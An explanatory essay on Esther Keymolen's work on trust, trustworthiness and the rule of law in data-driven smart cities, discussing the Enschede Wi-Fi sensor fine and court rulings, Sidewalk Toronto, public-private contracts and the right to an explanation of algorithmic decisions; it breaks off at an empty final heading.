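# Esther Keymolen on trust, the rule of law and data-driven smart cities

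## What Keymolen means by trust, and why a city needs it

Esther Keymolen is a philosopher of technology and professor of digital technology regulation at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She mainly studies what trust is and what happens to it when people deal with one another through phones, platforms and databases. She and the legal scholar Astrid Voorwinden applied this work to cities in *Can we negotiate?* (2019), an article in the *International Review of Law, Computers & Technology*. They argued that "smart city" systems push aside trust and the rule of law (the principle that law binds everyone, government included), both of which a city needs as a political community. Keymolen made the same argument that year in *When Cities Become Smart, Is There Still Place for Trust?*, a four-page opinion piece for the *European Data Protection Law Review*.

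According to Tilburg University, Keymolen has a bachelor's degree in jazz and pop singing and three philosophy degrees from Rotterdam, spent nearly three years on the staff of the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy, and has been a full professor since April 2022. Her work advising the municipality of Eindhoven and the national police on the ethics of data and technology also began in 2022, after the two 2019 texts appeared. Voorwinden later wrote *The privatised city* (2021), about technology and public-private partnerships, at the University of Groningen.

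Keymolen and Voorwinden use the term "smart city" for a city that gathers data, analyses it, and uses the results to run services and make policy. The data comes from sensors, cameras, travel cards, smart meters and apps. The analysis may be a statistical model, a dashboard or a search across several databases. The uses range from adjusting infrastructure automatically to deciding where the police should patrol. On a shopping street, for example, small receivers pick up the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals of passing phones. Software turns the signals into an hourly count of visitors, which the municipality consults when it decides, say, whether to send a patrol on Saturday night. Keymolen and Voorwinden admit that the label "smart" is vague, that it came out of corporate marketing, and that real projects differ a great deal. But the projects all rely on technology to oversee and steer an environment.

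### Acting as if one knew

Keymolen begins with the fact that people cannot know what others are thinking. Others may want different things, and they are free to act in ways no one foresaw. The future is also uncertain, because many futures are possible and only one will happen. In her doctoral thesis, *Trust on the Line* (2016), Keymolen takes both uncertainties from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who published a book on trust in 1968.

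Uncertainty calls for trust only when something is at stake and the outcome depends on somebody whose actions one cannot control. A mother who leaves her child with a babysitter has a great deal to lose, and for the evening the sitter decides what happens. Trust therefore also involves power, which the mother expects the sitter not to abuse.

Luhmann proposed that trust reduces complexity, by which he meant that there are more possibilities than anyone can prepare for. A mother who tried to weigh every way the evening might go would never leave the house. If she trusts the sitter, she sets the bad possibilities aside and behaves, in Luhmann's words, "as though the future were certain", even though any of them could still happen.

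Keymolen calls this a "functional fiction". It is a fiction because people act as if they were sure when they are not, and functional because acting this way brings about cooperation that no one could have guaranteed beforehand.

Keymolen openly borrows much of this account. Luhmann had already written that trust "rests on an illusion". She takes from the moral philosopher Annette Baier the idea that people who trust others accept their own vulnerability without letting it keep them from dealing with others. After Luhmann, she draws most on Guido Möllering, a scholar of organisations, who sorted the research on trust into three approaches. Some researchers treat trust as a calculation of other people's reliability, some as a routine that people follow without much thought, and some as a habit that grows out of repeated dealings. Möllering objected that all three describe what leads up to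 trust but leave out the leap of faith it requires. Even the best evidence falls short of certainty, so at some point a person must suspend the search for more and make that leap.

Keymolen adds a reason why the gap never closes, drawing on Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher who asked what distinguishes human life from that of plants and other animals. Plessner held that human beings can step back from their own experience and look at themselves from outside, a condition he called eccentric positionality. This leaves a permanent distance, which Keymolen calls a hiatus, between people and themselves, one another and the world. Trust bridges the hiatus for a while. Keymolen acknowledges that Luhmann would probably not have welcomed this addition, since he said of this branch of philosophy that he had "never liked it", but she uses Plessner's work anyway.

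If uncertainty among people is part of being human, and not just a lack of data that enough sensors might one day fix, then no sensor network can remove all of it, and a city government that promises to do so promises too much. But this doesn't show that a city ought to leave any particular uncertainty alone, such as how crowded a street will be on Saturday.

### A city of strangers

Keymolen and Voorwinden describe city life as a "being together of strangers", a phrase they take from the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Families and old friends can rely on a shared history. City dwellers depend on trust because they share stairwells, pavements and trains with people whose habits and beliefs they do not know, and must still arrange a common life with them.

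The two authors use "conflict" to mean the decisions a city has to make because something is scarce. They don't mean violence. The scarce thing may be energy or public services, room for competing rules about how to behave in a park, or power, including the right to take part in deciding. Each decision leaves somebody with less than they wanted, and few people can be certain that others will keep to it.

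Trust helps here because it lets people act while they still have doubts. It also keeps the terms of living together open to change, because people who trust one another have to consider the other side's interests and, in doing so, become clearer about their own. Personal freedoms also depend on other people, since one resident's privacy is worth little unless the neighbours respect it. The authors list social norms, law, contracts and technical controls as other things that hold a city together. These make strangers more predictable and so reduce the need for trust.

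The claim is weakest where city life is most anonymous. In her thesis, Keymolen follows Luhmann in distinguishing trust from confidence. A person who trusts has some choice and blames herself if things go wrong, while a person who has confidence considers no alternative and blames somebody else. A commuter who passes several hundred strangers on her way to work mostly has confidence, since she has made no choice. The 2019 article uses "trust" for both. Its argument fits neighbours who must agree on the use of a square much better than it fits passers-by, because settling conflicts is when residents take a risk on one another.

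### The underground railway and the street sensor

Luhmann and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens both observed that people now also rely on large systems, such as banks, hospitals and air traffic, that they cannot inspect. System trust is trust in such a system and in the people who run and check it. Keymolen and Voorwinden extend Young's phrase, describing the smart city as a being together of strangers and systems. They identify four supports for system trust. An underground railway has all four, while the street sensor that counts phones is much weaker on them.

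The most basic support for trust in a system is the belief that it does its job. A passenger expects the train to take her from one station to another. When it breaks down, she notices at once and trusts it less. She cannot judge the sensor this way, because she never requested a service from it, cannot tell whether it is working, and cannot work out its purpose from the word "smart".

The passenger also relies on experts. She lacks the access, time and training to examine the brakes, so engineers and inspectors do it for her. On the street, data protection law and privacy assessments can do roughly the same for a sensor. The authors ask whether such checks are robust enough, which a passer-by has little chance of finding out.

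Giddens used the term "facework" for the role of the people who stand between a system and its public. On the underground, these are the staff who help a confused traveller through the gates. Keymolen illustrates the idea with a flight she took from the Netherlands to Canada. She is afraid of flying, and although she knew the accident statistics and the airline's good record, she still studied the cabin crew for signs of nerves. A flight attendant's smile reassured her enough to take her seat. Her anxiety returned when the crew drew their curtain after take-off, even though she knew they could not have prevented a crash. The street sensor has nobody beside it to explain what it does or take a complaint.

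It is harder to say how much that absence matters. One nervous passenger is weak evidence, and the two theorists Keymolen relies on disagree. Luhmann emphasized a system's internal controls, while Giddens emphasized the staff whom the public meets. If Luhmann is closer to the truth, a city could lose little by doing without such staff, provided that its inspections were good and people knew about them.

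The last support for trust is other people's example. A full platform is reassuring, because so many passengers would hardly keep using a dangerous railway. Everyone in the shopping street "uses" the sensor too, but nobody chose to, and the authors remark that the only way to opt out of a datafied city is to move away. The crowd in the street is therefore no evidence that the sensor deserves trust, whereas a crowd of passengers who could have taken the bus is some evidence that the railway does.

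### Trustworthiness and control

People may trust a system that does not deserve it. Keymolen and Voorwinden therefore distinguish trust from trustworthiness, the degree to which a person or system actually acts as those who trust it expect. An app with a tidy design and the city's logo may win its users' trust while the company behind it misuses their data, and that trust can last as long as the misuse stays hidden. Keymolen and Voorwinden expect the problem to grow because designers now try to make products that invite trust. A survey in which residents say they trust a city's systems would therefore measure the residents' attitudes but provide very little evidence that the systems are trustworthy.

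A control-based strategy deals with uncertainty by collecting information, predicting what will happen and preventing unwanted outcomes, whereas trust leaves some of the risk in place and lets people live with it. Control makes outcomes more certain, the authors write, "at the price of less freedom to choose and act".

In *Trust in the networked era* (2018), Keymolen shows the difference with a hotel key, an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A hotel owner wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out, but they forget, despite polite requests and a sign. Attaching a heavy weight to the key ring works, since nobody wants to carry it around Paris. The owner still needs some trust, because a stubborn guest can walk off with both key and weight. A plastic key card removes even that need, because a lost card costs next to nothing and trust is only needed when something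 is at stake.

Keymolen adds the next step, a phone that opens the door. Hilton put 500 million dollars into a digital system of this kind in 2014. The owner no longer has to worry about keys, but the phone can also collect information about the guest, who has only limited control over it and comes to depend on how the hotel behaves. The hotel's control has therefore created a need for the guest to trust the hotel.

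The heavy key ring also shows that the two strategies can be combined. A city with ticket gates still relies on trust. Keymolen and Voorwinden object to a city in which control becomes the dominant way of dealing with uncertainty. Keymolen similarly writes in the opinion piece that trust is a way to endure vulnerability, whereas data-driven systems offer the prospect of reducing it.

### Fiction or credulity?

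If trust is a "fiction" in which people act as if they knew what they do not know, trusting citizens seem gullible, and a city that wants more trust seems to want more gullible citizens. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, printed in Leiden University's *Esther Keymolen gave a presentation on Trust in the Networked Era*, Keymolen herself asked whether trust, which is always somewhat blind, can become "too blind" and turn into "sheer hope". The abstract does not answer the question.

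Keymolen's other texts allow an answer. Credulous people believe something false, whereas the hotel owner who hands over a key knows that some guests will forget to return it. He hands it over anyway because he has a hotel to run. This is only part of the answer, because Keymolen also grants that people often trust without noticing. Someone who lends a friend a scarf may realise that she trusted the friend only after the friend leaves it on a train.

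A better reply is that trust, unlike mere hope, has grounds. Reasons, routines and earlier dealings never add up to proof, but they give a person some basis for the leap. Luhmann thought that people normally build trust by degrees, starting with small favours and moving on to larger risks. Laws and institutions reduce how much they must take on faith.

Trustworthiness concerns whether the grounds for trust are good. The thesis proposes examining the trustworthiness of online systems under four headings. Context is what users experience. Construction is how engineers have designed the device and its software. Curation is about who runs the system and what they want from it. Codification covers the laws, terms and technical rules that apply. Keymolen intends these headings to help ethicists and policymakers judge whether people are giving their trust "in a justified manner".

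An assessor can use the scheme to decide what to examine, but not to decide how much must be in order before trust is reasonable. The idea of a functional fiction cannot settle that either, since a swindler's victim also relies on a fiction that works until the money is gone. The answer has to depend on trustworthiness, so somebody must be able to check for it. The passer-by in the shopping street cannot, and if she does not know that the sensor exists, she has no expectations of it and has made no leap. She may well trust the city in general, but it is hard to see how, on Keymolen's account, she could be trusting the sensor. A municipality would be mistaken to take her silence for trust.

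## How smart city systems change the position of citizens

A passer-by who does not know about the sensor in a shop cannot object to it. Keymolen and Voorwinden think this matters politically, because people who do not know how a city observes them can hardly take part in deciding what it does with the results. They use the term "de-subjectivation" for treating citizens as objects to measure and steer, and no longer as people who take part in politics. Keymolen uses the term "invisible visibility" for the way data makes people visible without their being able to see how.

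### From taking part to supplying data

Many smart city projects are advertised as "citizen-centric". Residents can report a broken street lamp through an app or answer a poll, and their phones supply data as they walk past a device that counts passers-by. In each case, residents contribute information about a problem but may have no access to the process of solving it. *Can we negotiate?* describes such citizens as "incidental to the data flows", a phrase it takes from Linnet Taylor and colleagues.

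The authors argue that a city uses polls to measure which policies its residents will accept. A resident can pick one of the answers, but she cannot use the poll to say that the city should handle the matter without collecting data. This is what they mean when they say that participation leaves no room to challenge the framework of smartness itself. If their complaint is about turning opinions into numbers, it goes too far, since elections do that too. A better complaint is that the city writes the questions and usually doesn't have to act on the results, whereas an election binds the people in power.

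The authors also worry that "data doubles" will come to stand in for people. A data double is a profile built from records such as travel card data and meter readings. An official who consults the profile instead of meeting the woman it describes can't find out why she stopped taking the bus, or hear her ask for something that nobody measured.

In Camden, New Jersey, a network called Eye in the Sky lets residents watch their neighbourhood through surveillance cameras. A resident who sees something suspicious contacts a "technician", who calls the police, so nobody sees her dealing with them. This protects residents who fear revenge, a benefit the authors do not weigh. They are concerned that she decides alone, on her own screen, what counts as suspicious. A young man on the corner has no chance to explain himself to her, and the neighbours never discuss how people may use the corner. Residents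 become sensors of one another's behaviour, and a disagreement about shared space is handled as a technical matter.

The French city of Nice introduced Reporty, an Israeli app that let residents make video calls to the police about anything from graffiti and floods to robbery and assault. The mayor said that it protected residents, but the French data protection authority halted it for violating data protection law. The paper's argument about negotiation applies better to graffiti than to floods, because neighbours may disagree about what to do with a painted wall but don't need to negotiate over whether to report a flood. The case also shows that such a system can be challenged successfully, although here a regulator stopped it.

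The authors claim that these systems discourage other kinds of engagement, but they give no evidence from Camden or Nice, such as a fall in attendance at public meetings. A resident who watches the cameras may well go to meetings too.

### Eleven sensors in Enschede

Keymolen and Voorwinden cite CityTraffic, a Dutch product that counts passers-by from their phones' signals, as an example of how cities capture data without people's active involvement. The Dutch city of Enschede hired the company behind it to find out what the municipality's investments in the city centre had achieved, and began measuring around the clock on 6 September 2017.

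The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the system in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2021), its decision to fine the city. Eleven sensors, each with a range of 20 to 30 metres, hung in shops. When a phone with its Wi-Fi switched on came within range, the sensor picked up its MAC address, a number that identifies the device, along with the time and the signal strength. Software replaced the address with a code and sent the record to a server. A phone received the same code at every sensor, so the company could count a shopper once even if she passed all eleven.

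The same feature made it possible to follow her. The Dutch trade publication Computable distinguished between counting the phones near a sensor and recording which phone passes which sensor over a longer period. The company in Enschede stored six to seven months of records. From January 2019 it cut off part of each code, but the authority still found clear patterns in the data. Such patterns could reveal where a person lived or worked, or that she had visited a medical institution. The system processed data from roughly 1.8 million devices between May 2018 and April 2020.

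A shopper therefore contributed to the city's review of its own spending merely by walking past with a phone, but this did not let her say whether the city had spent the money well. In this respect Enschede fits the account of de-subjectivation, but it fits the account of data doubles less well. The stored records amounted to a crude profile of each phone's owner, but the municipality received only estimates of visitor numbers, so its officials had no profile to mistake for the person.

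### Seen without seeing

Invisible visibility begins with not knowing how one is being observed. Keymolen and Voorwinden cite 2018 research by Marjolein Heezen and colleagues indicating that Dutch citizens are generally unaware of the sensors that gather data on their behaviour. Without that knowledge, people also do not know what they stand to lose. Enschede did publish information on its website, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the website misinformed the public about a filter the company ran each night, which was meant to remove city-centre residents from the stored data. It also found that the filter missed some of these residents.

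Citizens also do not know who is observing them. Enschede had hired one company, which hired another to maintain the sensors and process the data. Keymolen points out in her opinion piece that even people who are aware of such systems may not know whom to hold accountable.

Finally, people cannot see what effect the data has. A city may use a count to decide whether to ban alcohol in an area, and later to check whether a policy met its targets. A company may use the same data to develop or advertise its products. A shopper in Enschede could hardly have traced any decision about the city centre back to her walk through it.

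Keymolen and Voorwinden draw on the philosophers Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who set two conditions for trusting oneself to a technology. The technology must leave people room to form an explicit relation to its influence on their lives, rather than dominate them. People must also be able to "read" this influence and have the skill to "appropriate" the technology, or make it their own. Both conditions hold if a cyclist notices that her route app favours main roads and decides to take a side street anyway. Keymolen and Voorwinden argue that the smart city meets neither condition, because people can't see where their data goes or what it does.

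The Wi-Fi sensors in Enschede hardly dominated anyone, since shoppers could walk wherever they liked. But a shopper who did not know about the sensors could not form an explicit relation to them, let alone read or appropriate them. Her lack of knowledge kept the conditions from being met, and they would have been closer to being met for someone who understood how Wi-Fi works.

The paper's remark that people can opt out only by leaving the city is too strong for this case. Shoppers in Enschede could switch off their Wi-Fi or use the company's opt-out filter. Both options were useless to anyone who had not heard of the sensors. The filter also gave incomplete protection because it ran at night, after the day's records had reached the server.

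### How the Enschede case ended

In July 2018 a complainant asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens to take action against the city, and two similar complaints followed. The municipality had the sensors switched off from 1 May 2020. In March 2021 the authority fined it 600,000 euros for processing personal data without a legal basis. Dave Borghuis took credit for the fine in a 2022 talk, *How I made the municipality pay a 600.000 euro fine*, but the municipality ultimately did not have to pay.

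The dispute was about whether the records were personal data, which European law defines as information about an identified or identifiable person. The authority accepted that a MAC address does not directly reveal its owner, but argued that staff at the company processing the data could find out who it was. For instance, if a phone crossed the centre every night between four and five, an employee could go there and see who was walking through the empty streets.

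The district court of Overijssel annulled the fine in February 2024. According to the law firm BarentsKrans' *Data & Privacy Update* (2024), the court held that the authority should have investigated whether anyone could reasonably be expected to use such methods, and not only whether they were possible in theory. The head of the sensor supplier told Computable the ruling had established that the sensors met strict privacy standards.

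The authority appealed, and on 29 July 2026 the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, let the annulment stand. Gemeente.nu's *Raad van State* (2026), a report for municipalities, presents this as agreement with the district court. The Dutch judiciary's summary, in Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2026), gives a narrower reason. The authority had argued for the first time in court that the city could use the addresses and locations to count unique visitors, and that this alone meant the city had directly identified people. The Council of State refused to consider this argument because the authority could have made it in its original decision. The authority had not otherwise contested the substance of the district court's judgment.

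The courts therefore never established that counting people in this way is lawful, and the supplier overstated its legal victory. The courts also did not rule that MAC addresses fall outside data protection law. In April 2026, the Dutch state secretary for justice and security, Van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that MAC addresses can be personal data.

The case suggests that citizens have at least some ability to challenge a smart city system, since a complaint led to an investigation and a large fine. But eight years after that complaint, it was still unresolved whether counting shoppers amounts to identifying them. The proceedings also never addressed whether Enschede should count shoppers in its centre this way, which is the kind of question Keymolen and Voorwinden want residents to settle.

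### Do people trust these systems less?

Keymolen and Voorwinden write that smart city technologies and ideas "oust" trust. If this were simply true, people who live with such systems should be losing trust in them or in one another. The available studies are mostly about trust in governments and their technology, and the findings are mixed.

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam held eight focus groups in 2014 and 2015 and published the results in 2019. They chose groups they expected to be critical or supportive, including technology developers, schoolchildren, sex workers and people at risk of ethnic profiling, rather than a representative sample. Participants felt highly visible and were unsure who was watching them, much as Keymolen's term suggests. Yet they generally trusted the government more than companies and accepted data collection in return for services and safety. One student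 accepted monitoring on Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven, reasoning that the government could do what it wanted with a Dutch citizen's data, but the researchers pointed out that the street was a corporate test site. The sex workers were much warier, because official registration could expose them to violence.

*Trust-Affording Action* (Rannisto and Vainionpää, 2025), a later study, helps explain why trust survives such uncertainty. Rannisto and Vainionpää used diaries and interviews to follow a group of Finns from 2020 to 2023. They began with ten people who were getting used to a Covid-19 contact-tracing app and added five in 2022. The last interviews were about a fictional use of AI by Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution.

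The participants usually did not think about trust. Rannisto and Vainionpää call this "quiet trust", a habit that people examine only when something new appears or goes wrong. One mother began to question the game Pokémon Go when the camera on her child's phone seemed to focus on their home more than on the Pokémon. She told the child to point the phone at a white wall. When participants had to decide whether to trust a service, they most often judged the organisation behind it. Several trusted AI at Kela because they trusted Kela. In national surveys, by contrast, only 15 per cent of Finns in 2023 and 19 per cent in 2024 said they trusted AI services.

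Quiet trust is close to what Luhmann called confidence, and a hidden sensor is unlikely to disturb it. It could therefore survive in a smart city, but its survival would be little evidence of what the city's systems are like.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has much broader evidence. For the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), researchers used a 2025 survey that asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. On average, 35 per cent were confident of none and 22 per cent of five or six. The 35 per cent need not all be distrustful, because the OECD did not count a neutral answer as confidence. People expected practical benefits more often than proper treatment:

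| Outcome of government AI use | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about its use | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, as in Finland, but countries with high trust were not always more optimistic than others. People who said they could explain AI were also more positive than those who did not know the term. This suggests that people do not trust data systems only because they do not understand them, although someone who can explain AI may still not know what their own city does with it.

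None of these studies compares trust before and after a city installed its sensors, so they can't show whether the sensors reduced trust. The OECD survey was about AI in government generally, not street sensors.

If people do go on trusting, Keymolen and Voorwinden can reply that trust is not trustworthiness, so people's trust may be misplaced. A resident of central Enschede who believed what the city's website said about the filter, for example, was wrong to trust the city. But if low trust shows damage and high trust shows that people have been fooled, no survey could ever count against their argument. Their claim that citizens lose the means to tell whether their trust is justified is more defensible. In Enschede, it took an official investigation, with visits to the shops and the contractor's office, to discover how the system worked.

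### A paradigm and a handful of cities

One could object that *Can we negotiate?* treats marketing language and a few striking projects as if they were the smart city in general. The paper anticipates this objection by presenting its subject as a "paradigm", a shared understanding of what cities are and how they work. It follows the urban scholar Maroš Krivý, who argued that the "truth-effects" of smartness matter as much as its concrete realities. For example, police chiefs who believe that enough data will predict disorder may treat disorder as a problem of prediction even where the software performs badly.

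This is a good reason to study the ideas behind smart cities, but not to assume that those ideas have the same effects everywhere, as the paper sometimes does. Its claim that the smart city fails Kiran and Verbeek's conditions is about what actual citizens can see and do, which depends on the project. The conclusion is more careful, saying that the elements of the smart city "risk" replacing citizens with data doubles and trust with control.

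One of their own examples shows why the caution is needed. The American city of Pittsburgh offers its residents Burgh's Eye View, an online map of building code violations, arrests and police charges. The map depends on data as much as the sensors in Enschede did, but it lets residents see what the authorities have been doing. A resident who finds many arrests on her street and few on the next can take the map to a council meeting and ask why.

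## What private partners and data-driven decisions do to the rule of law

A Pittsburgh resident who asks her council about the arrests on her street assumes the councillors can find the answer and have the power to act on it. Both assumptions may be wrong if a company runs the system under a confidential contract. Keymolen and Voorwinden treat this as a threat to the rule of law, which they think a city needs as much as trust.

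### A standard for settling conflicts

*Can we negotiate?* starts from a "thin" definition of the rule of law, which says only that law binds everyone. It then takes up the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's problem that a ruler who answers only to his own rules is not truly bound by anything. Legal systems try to solve this with the separation of powers, checks and balances, and democratic control. Broader definitions of the rule of law also require laws that people can find and predict, accountable government, due process, and fair trials before independent courts. The broadest include human rights.

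The authors use the values as standards for how a city settles conflicts over scarce things, without picking one of these definitions. Suppose a city is deciding where to put surveillance cameras. Under a standard of democratic control, residents would have a say at several stages. Under a standard of transparency, they could see all the information behind the decision. A city that cared only about cost might accept the cheapest bid.

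This loose use of the term treats the rule of law as one set of values among others, such as efficiency, and blurs the difference between a city that breaks the law and one that is merely secretive. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, instead uses six principles of EU law: legality, legal certainty, the prohibition of arbitrariness, equality before the law, judicial review and the separation of powers. Her list does not include citizens' say in policy as a separate principle. Some of what Keymolen and Voorwinden call damage to the rule of law is better described as a lack of democracy, which is possible even in a city that obeys every law.

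### From citizens to customers

Keymolen and Voorwinden argue that smart city projects shift a city's decisions towards market values. Voorwinden traces the shift to the 2008 financial crisis, when cities were short of money and technology companies were looking for new customers. IBM sold cities software that brought their data together on an "executive dashboard". It also ran a competition and sent each winner a team of its engineers, who advised on urban planning and the administration's internal organisation as well as technology.

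A company that helps pay for a pilot project can influence which problems the city works on. It has reason to favour problems that its products can solve and that other cities will also pay to solve. The maker of a sensor that measures how full a litter bin is can sell it to a hundred cities, but no sensor can measure whether the tenants of a housing estate feel that the council ignores them. A municipality with few staff may therefore deal with the bins first, even if nobody decided that they matter more.

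The paper also objects that the smart city turns citizens into customers. Customers can choose between services and complain about bad ones, but citizens can also ask whether a service reaches people who are less profitable to serve, and whether the city should provide it at all. The paper warns that efficiency, competition and customer satisfaction could push aside equity, non-discrimination and universal service. Citizens also find it hard to object because the contracts between cities and companies are often secret or unintelligible.

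This contrast between public and private is too simple. Taxpayers want efficient services too, and Voorwinden concedes that elections give public bodies short-term interests of their own. She cites studies of the Dutch prison system that found that monitoring reports, detailed specifications and outside advice could make partnerships with companies more transparent and responsive than traditional procurement. But she also cites a 2018 European Court of Auditors report that found widespread shortcomings in partnerships with EU funding. Much seems to depend on the contract and on how well the public body supervises it. The 2019 article does not compare privately run smart city projects with publicly run ones, so it cannot show how much of the shift comes from the companies.

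### Sidewalk Toronto

The authors' main example is a plan for Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's lakefront. Waterfront Toronto, a development agency that the federal, provincial and city governments had jointly set up, held a competition for a partner. Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, won it in 2017. The call for proposals, Voorwinden notes, also invited the partner to devise governance and legal frameworks, so the winner would help write the rules for its own project.

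Residents raised concerns about privacy and security, and asked for more openness about the project's budget of 50 million US dollars. The organisers responded with public meetings, but critics complained that these came late, required registration and left out basic facts about the partnership. An advisory panel on ethical questions followed in April 2018, but it met without the media and its members had to sign strict confidentiality agreements. The organisers also announced a non-binding public consultation. Meanwhile, Sidewalk Labs lobbied federal departments.

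Two experts resigned in October 2018. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk Labs, thought the company was too weakly committed to "privacy by design" (building privacy protection into a technology from the start). Saadia Muzaffar left the advisory panel and criticised Waterfront Toronto's "apathy and utter lack of leadership" in the face of public distrust. According to *Can we negotiate?*, it became clear in November that the city council would not vote on the project, which left the decision to Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs. The paper concludes that the project had compromised transparency, accountability, checks and balances, democratic control and privacy.

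Their account stops there, but the project went on for another year and a half. In June 2019 Sidewalk Labs published a plan that extended beyond Quayside to about 190 acres. By then residents had started a campaign called Block Sidewalk. In October 2019 the company agreed to keep to the original 12 acres and dropped its proposal for a special trust to govern the data. On 7 May 2020, before Waterfront Toronto's board had voted on the final plan, Sidewalk Labs withdrew. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said economic uncertainty during the pandemic had made the project too hard to finance without giving up core parts of it.

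The ending supports part of the authors' case. Residents never got a binding say, and the company left for what it described as financial reasons. In a stronger property market it might have stayed. But the opponents had some power, since the plan shrank after months of public criticism. They exercised it mainly through the press and their own campaign, and much less through the organisers' meetings and panel. They may also have contributed to the financial problem, because the company could earn less from a smaller site. Doctoroff had an obvious interest in blaming the market rather than the opposition.

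Toronto also shows why the distinction between law and democracy matters. The meetings and the panel were poor ways of involving the public, but the authors do not claim they were illegal, and a court could have done little about them.

### Lock-in and the limits of data protection

Voorwinden's 2021 article examines why technology partnerships are riskier than, say, a contract for road repairs. One danger is that a technology has values built into it. Software that flags suspicious behaviour will make mistakes, and its designers have to decide whether to accept more false alarms or more missed incidents. That choice affects people on the street, but if the source code is a trade secret, neither they nor the city may be able to find out what the designers chose.

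The other danger is vendor lock-in, where changing suppliers would cost so much that a customer stays with one it would rather leave. A city that stores ten years of traffic data in a format only one company's software can read is locked in. Voorwinden cites European Commission figures published in 2013, in which 40 per cent of public authorities thought changing their computer systems would cost too much because they would have to change many other systems too. A quarter feared they could not transfer their information. Lock-in weakens accountability, because a city that cannot leave a supplier has little to threaten it with. It also weakens elections, because a new council inherits the old council's supplier.

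Data protection law helps less than one might expect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives most of the responsibility to the "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, rather than the "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the city is the controller, it depends on a company and its subcontractors for information, as Enschede did. If the city and the company are joint controllers and have not divided their duties clearly, each can refer a resident's request to the other.

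A public authority usually needs a basis in legislation to process personal data for its tasks, whereas a company that acts as sole controller can often rely on its own "legitimate interests". Voorwinden points out that involving a company may therefore remove a democratic check. The GDPR also applies only to personal data, so it doesn't help a resident who thinks the city is paying too much or has bought a system it can never replace.

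### Public duties by contract

As a remedy, Voorwinden proposes "publicisation", the American legal scholar Jody Freeman's term for extending the norms of public law to private companies that do public work. Freeman wanted to do this mainly through contracts, as an alternative to either refusing to privatise or privatising and hoping for the best.

A city that buys a crowd-monitoring system could write the contract so that the company must disclose the source code and error rates. If the company objects that this would help its competitors, the city could settle for disclosure to an outside auditor. The contract could also require the company to share its data publicly and use open standards, so that another supplier could take over. Performance targets, like those for energy savings and response times in a Dijon contract, would let the city check whether it is getting what it paid for.

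Officials who would rather avoid scrutiny may not ask for such clauses. A city that does ask needs the expertise to check compliance and may have to compensate the company for revealing trade secrets. Voorwinden adds that smart city projects often begin as small experiments whose partners do not yet know what they will make, so precise targets are hard to write. Strict terms may also drive companies away. Residents are not parties to the contract, so if the company breaks its promise of openness, they will generally depend on the city to enforce it, and the city may prefer to keep its partner happy.

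Voorwinden's later work suggests that these difficulties are common. In *Regulating the Smart City in European Municipalities*, a study of Amsterdam, she found that responsibility was spread across several departments and public-private networks, which made it harder for the municipality to act as a regulator. In *Experimenting with collaboration in the Smart City* (2023), Voorwinden, van Bueren and Verhoef examined four "living labs" in Amsterdam, where public bodies, researchers and companies try out technology together. None of the partnerships explicitly included citizens, and the municipality often issued permits for experiments in which it was a partner.

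### What an explanation is for

Contracts and partnerships affect a city's residents collectively, but a data-driven decision can also affect one person, who then needs to know why it was made. The US state of Idaho used an algorithm to set care budgets for disabled adults. When some of them sued after sudden cuts, it emerged that the formula lowered budgets for some needs that should have raised them. Smuha recounts that a record of "other neurological impairment" lowered a person's budget by 8,095 dollars, and a high need for help with eating lowered it by 5,715 dollars.

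Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes (2018) observe in *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making* that public bodies used to design the rules in their automated systems deliberately, but data analysis increasingly produces them. An official can then unknowingly apply a rule that contradicts the purpose of the law. Smuha grants that software can also keep officials within the law by making it harder to ignore a rule or do somebody a favour. She chose her cases because they went wrong, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

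In 2022, Keymolen and the philosopher Fleur Jongepier examined why people in such situations have a right to an explanation. They wrote mostly about medicine, but their argument is general. They reject the view that people deserve an explanation because a machine made the decision. No decision is purely a machine's, because people always choose the data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. Doctors can also fail to explain themselves, and a hurried doctor who phones a patient to announce heart surgery without giving reasons treats her no better than a computer would.

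Jongepier and Keymolen base the right to an explanation on deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and plans for one's own reasons and to act on them. A person cannot do this without knowing certain things. They propose that she has a right to an explanation if the missing knowledge matters to her central goals or way of life, and if some person or institution has it or is responsible for providing it. A hospital therefore owes her an explanation before an operation, but nobody owes her one for a blocked roundabout, even if it makes her late for a meeting.

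Jongepier and Keymolen also think that an explanation should give the people affected by a decision reasons rather than just causes, because people can evaluate and dispute reasons. If somebody asks Frederik why he ordered the vegetarian dish, he can give a cause, such as that his parents were vegetarians, or a reason, such as that eating less meat reduces emissions. Jongepier and Keymolen compare withholding reasons to lying, since both can leave a person unable to choose what she is really doing. In Idaho, a printout of the formula would have helped few of the people affected. They needed to know that their impairment had counted against them, so that they could object that this made no sense.

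Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide what people want from such explanations, and considers an alternative to the right. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary or unfeasible, according to a summary of their article by the research group MINT (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025). Jongepier and Keymolen can reply that the explanation has to come from the people behind the system, but this answers only half of the objection. An official can explain why the city uses a scoring model, but if nobody understands how the model reached one applicant's score, the applicant still lacks the reason for the decision about her. This would imply that a city should not use such a model for decisions this important, though Jongepier and Keymolen do not draw that conclusion.

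### What European law now provides

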